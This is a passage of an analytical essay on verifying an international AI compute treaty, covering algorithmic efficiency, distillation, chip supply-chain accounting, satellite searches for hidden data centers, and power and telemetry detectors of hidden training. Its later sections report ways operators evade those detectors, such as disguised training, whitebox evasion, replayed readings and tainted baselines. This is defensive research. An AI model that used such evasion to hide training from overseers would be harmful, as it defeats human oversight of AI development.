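|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Rahman, under a treaty | 11.4 | 13.6 |
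| 1.6× | Gundlach | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| 3× | Trend from 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20× | MIRI | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Drafters would therefore have to pick a limit without knowing whether it would last a decade or less than two years. Epoch AI considers the evidence poor, because developers rarely publish their training compute and models can do better on benchmarks than in real use. But it still thinks the compute needed to reach a given capability probably falls several-fold each year. One of its examples is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to five each year.

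Chips are getting cheaper as well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this would multiply what a secret project could do with the same budget by about 4.5 each year.

Verification hardware may not arrive in time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would shrink by a factor of 400 to 6,600 over those 5.5 to 8 years.

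### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also take abilities from a model that someone else has paid to train. In distillation, as the industry loosely uses the word, a strong model writes a large number of answers and a weaker one trains on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with smaller Qwen models trained on its output. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 percent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 percent.

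About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough to train a copy. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the larger copy would require about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is a thirteenth of the level at which monitoring starts under MIRI's draft treaty, and 16 H100s could complete the training in about 17 hours.

These figures make distillation look more powerful than it is. The Qwen models had already gone through much larger training runs of their own. The copies also did worse on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5 percent, the 32-billion-parameter copy 62.1 and the smallest 33.8. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

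A White House memorandum of April 2026 also played down such copies, saying that unauthorized distillation doesn't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example.

### Gains after the main training run

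Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their ability comes from post-training and from the compute they use on each answer, and a count of pre-training compute includes neither. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they were as big an advance on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this decline, so it may have been temporary.

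A state could also get more out of a permitted model by running it for longer. This takes chips, but fewer each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make it about three times cheaper each year to run a model of a given ability. Verifiers who monitor only training would miss gains made this way.

### Training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes distributed training, in which one developer spreads a run over several clusters, from decentralized training, in which members of a community contribute their own machines. Policymakers often confuse the two. Distributed training is the greater worry for a treaty between states, because a government could split a run among sites that each fall below the reporting limit.

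Low-communication training, which weakens bandwidth caps, also makes a secret run harder to notice from outside. In Rahman's simulations, a violator could match GPT-4's estimated training compute with 101 sites of 16 chips each, using $91 million of hardware. Such runs need less than 40 megabits per second per site, while an average American connection uploads at 57 megabits per second and downloads at 310. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer could see only its volume and destination, and Rahman thinks the operator could disguise both.

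The resulting model would be only as good as one trained at a single site with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half of GPT-4's total. Nobody has attempted a training run that large with these methods. The largest published one, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the lowest proposed threshold for a ban. Rahman fitted the main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times that number.

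Rahman doesn't conclude that treaties are hopeless. Spreading out a training run wastes compute, so a cheater has to obtain more chips, which makes a registry that tracks most chips more useful. Rahman would combine such a registry with limits on memory, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

### Proving a negative

Even with a generous threshold, the verifier must still show that something is not happening. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a warning from the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and no scientist could calculate how many inspections would be enough. Each government's number reflected how much doubt it was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year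 did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

Opponents of a full ban exploited the remaining doubt. A state could in theory muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real but difficult, and opponents treated the mere possibility as reason enough to reject the ban. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects the same fight over compute thresholds, because a critic can always think of another way to hide a training run.

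Daley concludes that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. Giving inspectors more access exposes more secrets, so the inspected state restricts what it shows. The restrictions leave more uncertainty, which critics in the inspecting state use to demand still more access.

Statistical sampling does little to rule out hidden sites. At a declared data center, the verifier draws records from a complete list, so 3,000 clean checks can show that false records are rare. Nobody has a complete list of undeclared chips, so clean results at declared sites are no evidence that other sites don't exist. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if verifiers can't find hidden facilities, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

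Some critics reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, call meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible". Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. They also expect uneven compliance, since American law would bind American companies while China's leaders ignored the rules. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that politics makes meaningful arms control between such adversaries impossible.

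Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment. But this policy also relies on controlling hardware, and they admit that some restricted goods get through current export controls. Their historical evidence is even weaker as an argument about verification, because it describes a failure of enforcement. They say the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Their better point, about dual use, counts heavily against a treaty that tries to ban harmful uses of AI, but much less against one that limits the training of new models.

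### Does progress depend on scale?

The most direct reply to the skeptics concerns where efficiency gains come from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to match its original performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

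Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. Both help most in large runs. If this is right, a treaty that kept training runs small would also slow the algorithmic progress that threatens its threshold, and a hidden project with few chips would gain less from that progress than the headline rates suggest.

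The experiments were tiny, however, with no model larger than 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also largely leave out better data and post-training, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of recent progress and which a small project could exploit too.

Experience at the frontier gives some support to those who defend hardware controls. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and by November 2026 the largest known data center had computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. It doubts that cleverness and copying can fully make up for having a tenth of the compute.

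A seven-month lag gives little protection, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the leading models by only about four months in Epoch AI's 2026 data. Defenders of hardware controls can answer that followers catch up quickly partly because they copy the leader, so a treaty that stopped the leader would leave them nothing new to distill. This is a good argument about capabilities that no model has reached, but it doesn't apply to dangerous capabilities that already exist.

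### Lower limits and borrowed time

Governments could also lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to give the same protection. A single H100 could do that much work in two months. At Rahman's slower rate, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10^23, or a year's work for five H100s. Restrictions on research may therefore matter as much as inspections, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that their analysis does not determine how much research bans could slow the decline. Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitoring could cover a large share of compute from the beginning, so that it wouldn't have to expand as much later.

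A treaty can be worthwhile without lasting forever. Daley considers a modest agreement in which states declare their large training runs and accept monitoring but continue developing AI. It would give each side warning of what the other was building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside laboratory and data center staff could make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible at sites the inspectors know about, where most of the largest runs would happen for at least the first few years.

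However, slowing progress would make longer training runs worthwhile. A long run is usually a mistake today, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake it. Rahman uses a formula in which the longest sensible run is 1 / (h + s + i) years, where h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and investment. The result is about four and a half months at current rates and about two years under a strict treaty. With the extra time, a cheat could do the same work with fewer chips, but whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would also have longer to expose the run.

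### What would change the argument

A training run above 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections, with little loss of quality, would remove the main doubt about Rahman's extrapolation. It would strengthen the skeptics' case even more if a developer with little compute reached an important new capability first, without learning from a larger rival's models.

The defenders' case would be much stronger if someone repeated Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at a thousand times the scale, with modern data and post-training, and still found that small runs gained little. It would also be stronger if distilled models kept falling short on unfamiliar tasks, or if developers with less compute fell further behind.

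Once a treaty was in force, governments could test the best models that developers had trained within its limits. If those models kept improving as fast as before, the threshold would be failing even if inspectors found no violations.

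## Can undeclared chips, factories and data centers be found?

Inspectors can check for hidden chips by using factory records to estimate how many chips exist and comparing that total with what states have declared. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium for the same reason, and Ansari compares a chip registry to those accounts. If states have declared fewer chips than the estimate, inspectors would have grounds to look for a hidden data center and some idea of how big it could be.

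The history of nuclear safeguards shows the risk of relying on declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards originally concentrated on declared facilities, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Every weapons program they missed came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. A hidden AI project might finish its work in months, which leaves less time for either to happen.

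### Adding up the chips

A finished AI chip package contains one or more logic dies, which are small pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them that supply the data. A chip factory, or fab, prints many dies on each silicon wafer, tests them and discards the faulty ones. A packaging plant then joins the good dies to the memory. The yield is the share that works at each stage.

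Epoch AI uses chip sales to estimate how many components the chip designers consumed. An inspector could run the same formulas in reverse to get three upper limits on the number of chips:

- logic wafers × dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip × die yield × packaging yield
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield
- packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Suppose a company declares 900,000 chips, each with two large dies and eight memory stacks. Each logic wafer holds 60 dies and each packaging wafer holds 15 packages. These quantities are invented, but the yields cover Epoch AI's ranges of 50 to 85 percent for advanced dies and 95 to 99 percent for mature packaging.

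| Input | Quantity used | Chips it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 50,000 | 712,500 to 1,262,250 |
| Memory stacks | 8 million | 950,000 to 990,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 70,000 | 997,500 to 1,039,500 |

Memory sets the tightest limit. If the company has no memory stacks left over, it has failed to declare between 50,000 and 90,000 chips. Inspectors can't narrow this 40,000-chip range without better yield figures. If each chip is as fast as an H100, 40,000 such chips could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed limit on training, in about a year.

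Factories test every die, so their records contain the exact yield. Inspectors with full access could calculate output with almost no error, and their main uncertainty would be whether the records were honest. A fab that reported a yield of 60 percent instead of the true 70 percent could hide one in seven of its good dies. To turn them into chips, however, it would need memory and packaging that other companies also kept off their books. Such a conspiracy would be difficult if the companies were in different countries, but much easier if one government had influence over all of them.

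Analysts without access to the records have to estimate output from public information. Epoch AI does this for TSMC by dividing the company's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. Its quarterly estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The difference over the year is about 93,000 wafers, which at a die yield of 70 percent would be enough for about 1.9 million of the chips in the example.

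Another problem with wafer counts is that AI chips used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, so a cheat could pass off AI wafers as phone wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging are better to count. Four American chip designers took about 90 percent of the world's HBM that year and 87 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. With so few other buyers, a cheat's orders would be harder to hide.

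The accounts also have to cover unsold chips, which a count based on sales would miss. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold. NVIDIA may produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, which would put about 1.1 million between fab and sale at any time. Finished chips can go unsold for much longer. NVIDIA reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and export restrictions in April 2025 had stranded another 600,000 to 700,000 of its H20s.

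### Where the supply chain narrows

This kind of accounting is plausible because few companies make the critical parts. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten think production is so concentrated that states could halt it if tracking failed.

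The scarcest part changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the main constraint, probably until at least the end of 2027. Inspectors would benefit from focusing on whichever part is scarcest, because a cheater can't easily get more of it and legitimate buyers will notice if any goes missing.

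China has been building a separate chip supply chain. Its leading foundry, SMIC, has no EUV machines and relies on older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. These can produce near-frontier chips by exposing a layer several times, but this raises costs and causes more defects. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometer process at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

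Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own EUV machines until after 2030. *China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race*, published by the trade publication EMSNow, reports that a secret Chinese program has a partial working prototype. A prototype is still far from a machine that can run in a factory every day.

Memory is the tightest constraint on China's AI chip production, but inspectors can't reliably count the chips from domestic memory production alone. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026. China's two makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), CXMT and XMC, can supply enough for only about 240,000 of them. An inspector who estimated chip production from the two companies' records would therefore miss about five-sixths of Huawei's chips.

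Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the other chips use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before export controls tightened or smuggled in during 2025, and that 80,000 use HBM smuggled in more recently. The remaining 750,000 probably use a slower memory similar to the kind in phones, so counting HBM wouldn't reveal them.

A treaty would therefore need to inventory components as well as chips on the day it began. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks by December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026, which would simplify later accounting.

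Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's. A large percentage error in the accounts of Chinese chip production is therefore a small number of chips by world standards, but still far more than a secret project would need.

### Undeclared factories

A state that expected inspectors to track its known chip production might try to build a secret fab. It would need lithography machines and hundreds of other tools, a cleanroom, reliable power, ultrapure water, specialized gases and chemicals, and a large trained staff. It would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or a substitute, and somewhere to package the chips. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build such a supply chain secretly, and that international rules with whistleblower programs might be enough to expose one.

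Purchases of chipmaking equipment are probably the best lead, since few companies make the most advanced tools and the machines need spare parts and servicing for years. Customs records could also help. Ansari cites work by Ramli that used existing trade codes to trace semiconductors and identify countries that served as intermediaries for banned shipments. A draft treaty clause on the If Anyone Builds It website, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Chips become obsolete within a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built up its factories and then withdrew could keep making new chips for a long time.

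Barnett and colleagues suggest watching for the construction of new fabs and controlling supplies of materials such as silicon wafers. They would use satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that a fab had shut down. Power and water use are less helpful for finding a fab, because many other industrial plants use a lot of both around the clock. Recruitment may be more revealing. China's EUV program, for example, drew on Chinese nationals who had worked at ASML, and people with such rare skills are hard to replace without anyone noticing.

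Older processes make the search harder. DUV machines also make chips for cars and household electronics, so buying them isn't suspicious by itself, and many more factories have the basic equipment. A state could secretly convert part of an ordinary fab. Yields would be low, but a secret project may not need many wafers.

Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each and about half the computing power of an H100. A standard wafer has room for roughly 135 such dies. If 20 percent of the dies work, making 20,000 chips, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, would take about 1,500 wafers, not counting packaging losses. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines completed about 400,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so 1,500 is roughly eight hours of their output.

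This suggests that a state would find it easier to divert wafers from a large declared fab than to build a secret one. SMIC already has the tools, staff and suppliers. A few thousand extra wafers would hardly change its power use, so inspectors would need to be inside the plant to detect them. Scher and Thiergart propose human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and rate all of these as highly feasible within a year.

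At the fab, inspectors might count the blank wafers that arrive and compare the total with the number that pass through the lithography machines. They could watch the tests, record how many dies work, and see the faulty ones destroyed. The working dies would then travel under seal to the packaging plant, where another team would match them with the memory stacks. These checks would make a false yield figure much harder to maintain, because the fab would have to smuggle the missing dies out of the building.

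Inspectors and the host also have to agree on which buildings count as part of a facility. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes an enclosed bridge that carries wafers between two Chinese fabs. One was under American sanctions for making advanced logic chips, while the other could import equipment freely because it supposedly ran only older processes. The bridge effectively made them one factory. Inspectors with access to only one fab could not have reliably measured their combined output.

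Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a covert fab could produce frontier AI chips today or in the next few years. If a violation comes to require fewer chips, smaller and simpler fabs will become useful to a cheater. Even then, they expect a fab to be easier to find than the small data center that uses its chips.

### How much of the existing stock outsiders have found

Most of the chips that could be used to violate a new treaty already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the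 largest hidden cluster.

The bound is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI leaves unsold inventory out of its main figures and smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. Its estimates of smuggling through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Two articles by the newsletter ChinaTalk reach nearly the same figure for China's total computing power by different methods, but their agreement is weak evidence. One counted chips and cloud access and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated the demand from AI workloads at 2.8 million, but its author admitted to a good deal of guesswork and already knew the first figure.

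Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the group had located 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. On December 3 Epoch AI put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

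Most of this progress came from looking at more sites. The project covered only 13 large American data centers when it began, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It still concentrates on the largest sites and those that opened in 2024 or later, so the other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden. Most owners of the listed sites also made no effort to conceal them.

### What a satellite can see

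Epoch AI's researchers usually start their search for a data center with a news report, a company announcement or a building permit. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for instance, they searched satellite images of Madison County for newly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. A verifier looking for a secret facility would have no such lead and might have to search a whole country.

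Large AI data centers have distinctive features, including rows of cooling fans or towers, backup generators beside the buildings, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Epoch AI estimates how much power the computers use from the cooling equipment, and finds that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

This works in China as well as in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and the chips available to Huawei to estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Such estimates can help check whether a declaration is roughly right, but an estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.4 is much too loose to show that an operator has declared all the chips in a building.

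A program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 looks for data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They therefore treat 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, as the size below which satellite detection is unreliable.

The evidence for such a precise cutoff is thin. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might have worked well at 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how many larger sites there were. If there were 20, finding all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14 percent. They acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

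Their physical explanation is more persuasive. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it needs a large array of cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have any cooling tower, and most of those are much smaller. At one megawatt, ordinary air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets are enough. At 100 kilowatts, common air-conditioning units are enough.

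Their verdicts on three ways to find a data center are below. "If hidden" means that the owner is actively trying to conceal it.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work; partly if hidden | Work; partly if hidden | Work; partly if hidden |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work; fail if hidden | Work; fail if hidden | Partly; fail if hidden |
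| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Partly; fail if hidden | Partly; fail if hidden |
| 100 | 100 kW | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Some existing data centers suggest that even the easier cases may be hard to detect. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but a state with a secret project could use older, cooler chips and spread them out.

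### Electricity and other clues

Data centers use power at a steady rate day and night, which distinguishes them from offices and shops but not from smelters, paper mills, refrigerated warehouses or cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Inspectors could visit all the data centers above 10 megawatts within a few years, but probably not all those above 100 kilowatts.

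Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses 10 megawatts around the clock is worth inspecting. But the verifier needs the local utility's cooperation, and the state under suspicion may control the utility. An operator could also generate its own power, which is less suspicious than it used to be because large American data centers increasingly do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

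Other physical signals can be detected only at close range. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling compressors and fans, even underground, but someone has to place them near the suspected site. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the internal network, where an outside eavesdropper can't detect it. Aircraft can photograph a building in greater detail than satellites and from an angle, but only if the state allows them into its airspace.

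A state could also put its chips where their heat and power use would look normal, such as inside a chemical plant with its own cooling towers. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The workers who build the facility, deliver the chips and keep them running may be the weakest point in such a plan, because any of them could reveal it, though fewer people would know about a smaller project.

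How well satellites can enforce a treaty depends on its compute limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so satellites could enforce that limit reasonably well against a state that did little to disguise its buildings. The same site would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days. Even a site with 1,000 chips, which satellites can't reliably find, would reach it within five months. Enforcing a low limit would therefore depend on production accounts, whistleblowers and spies, and would depend on them more if the limit fell over time.

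### Two tests worth running

Governments could settle much of this with a blind search. A state that knows the location of every data center in one of its own regions could ask a foreign or independent team to find them using only satellite images and, in a second round, electricity records. The region should include sites between 1 and 10 megawatts, a size range for which evidence is missing, and some sites that engineers have disguised. The team would need to find 29 out of 29 sites in a size class to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it could find at least nine in ten. The organizers would also have to count false alarms, because a method that flags every hospital would be useless for directing inspectors.

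The search team would need to publish its method so that both sides could judge the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyze satellite images, and that SemiAnalysis sells access to its satellite-based model instead of making it public.

A trial audit could test the production accounts. A fab, a memory maker and a packaging plant would open one quarter's records to inspectors, after a separate team had secretly removed some chips from the books and altered the yields to match. The inspectors would then try to work out how many chips were missing. An error of less than 0.2 percent would be enough to hide the 40,000 H100s that could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, because NVIDIA's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s.

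## Can power and telemetry measurements reveal hidden training?

Once inspectors have located a data center declared as inference-only, they still have to check that it isn't secretly training a model. Network taps might reveal training, but a meter clamped to a power cable is much simpler. In 2026, several research teams tested whether power use and similar readings could reveal hidden training.

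### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate gradients at the same time and then pause to exchange them. They use less power during the pause, so the whole site's power draw falls and rises with every training step, often about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models chips that compute for 55 to 80 percent of each step and use about 30 percent less power during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) gives a much larger drop, 80 to 95 percent of a big cluster's load in a fraction of a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of about 67 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

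Engineers have recorded this kind of rhythm from outside a data center. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that contained a cycle repeating every 2.5 seconds. The engineers first mistook it for grid instability, but it came from data-center workloads.

Power draw is less regular during inference than during training because users send requests at different times and the server adds them to and removes them from its batch at every step. Training also uses roughly three times as much energy per token, since it runs the model forward and then calculates gradients, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward run.

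### Readings from the chip itself

NVIDIA chips report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second, which didn't measurably slow the chips. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to servers with eight data-center chips. Their classifier separated training from inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips running only inference would produce about 300 false alarms in every 30-second snapshot, so a verifier would have to combine many snapshots before accusing a site of hidden training.

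Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise. For each family, they trained the classifier on the others and tested it on that one, to simulate an operator using a new kind of disguise. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips. It did worst on single-chip runs by an operator who had studied an earlier version of the detector, catching 43 to 87 percent. It caught all of those disguises once the researchers added examples of them to its training data, but a state could keep inventing new ones.

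Rahman and Tajdari call it a disaster scenario when the operator knows how the detector works. The forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* argues that this should be the normal case between rival states, because each would insist on inspecting the detector before accepting it. That seems right, and it makes the 43 to 87 percent range more relevant to a treaty than the 98.2 percent figure, at least for small jobs.

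The telemetry signature of training seems to carry over between similar models. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a check fitted only to Llama models in training also identified Qwen models in training, while inference looked clearly different. BERT, an older type of language model, fell closer to the check's decision boundary.

All of these results assume that the operator has not falsified the readings. An operator who controls a machine's software could replay readings from an inference job while the chip trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require tamper-resistant counters, signed reports and secure boot for the monitoring software, which again raises the problem of securing a chip against its owner.

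### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid that problem by measuring the current with its own equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

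There was only one chip, so the rhythm of chips waiting for each other can't explain this result. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step. The update depends mostly on memory speed, so the current becomes quieter and changes its pattern. Accuracy was still 94.6 percent at about 38,000 readings a second, so very fast sampling wasn't essential.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training. The disguises broke up the weight updates, slowed the work down, or mixed it with inference. When tested on a type of disguise left out of its training, a classifier caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three types, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which hid small updates in a long stream of inference. Adding a check for the brief dip in current during an update raised this to at least 98 percent. The researchers had set the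 check to cause no new false alarms on their original recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which the researchers report a slowdown, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier trained to recognize cheating may fail when the operator cheats in a new way. A verifier can instead record the operator's declared work and flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts, and idling.

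The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, across five types of disguise, although it had never been given an example of training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran inference for only half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms during inference, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour.

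Kimpson also tried the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed the hardest hidden training run completely. Comparing the electrical current with the declared work avoided both errors, provided the original recordings were complete and had not been falsified.

That condition gives an operator a way to cheat. The check uses recordings of declared work to decide how unusual a reading must be before it raises an alarm. When training made up 5 percent of those recordings, detection of the hardest hidden run fell to zero, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly run known training jobs to test the monitor. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor that used a short recording from one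 day flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days.

The experiment used one small model (168 million parameters), and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. A commercial site serves many models to changing numbers of users, so inspectors would need to record much more normal behavior.

### A meter on the whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would be impractical at a site with 100,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on the power feed, which takes perhaps ten readings a second. The meter can't detect the weight updates of one chip, but the rhythm shared by thousands of chips should still show up in its readings.

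The rhythm drifts during a run because an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow every step. A detector that looks for one fixed frequency would lose the rhythm, so the researchers adapted a method used to track drifting signals in sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

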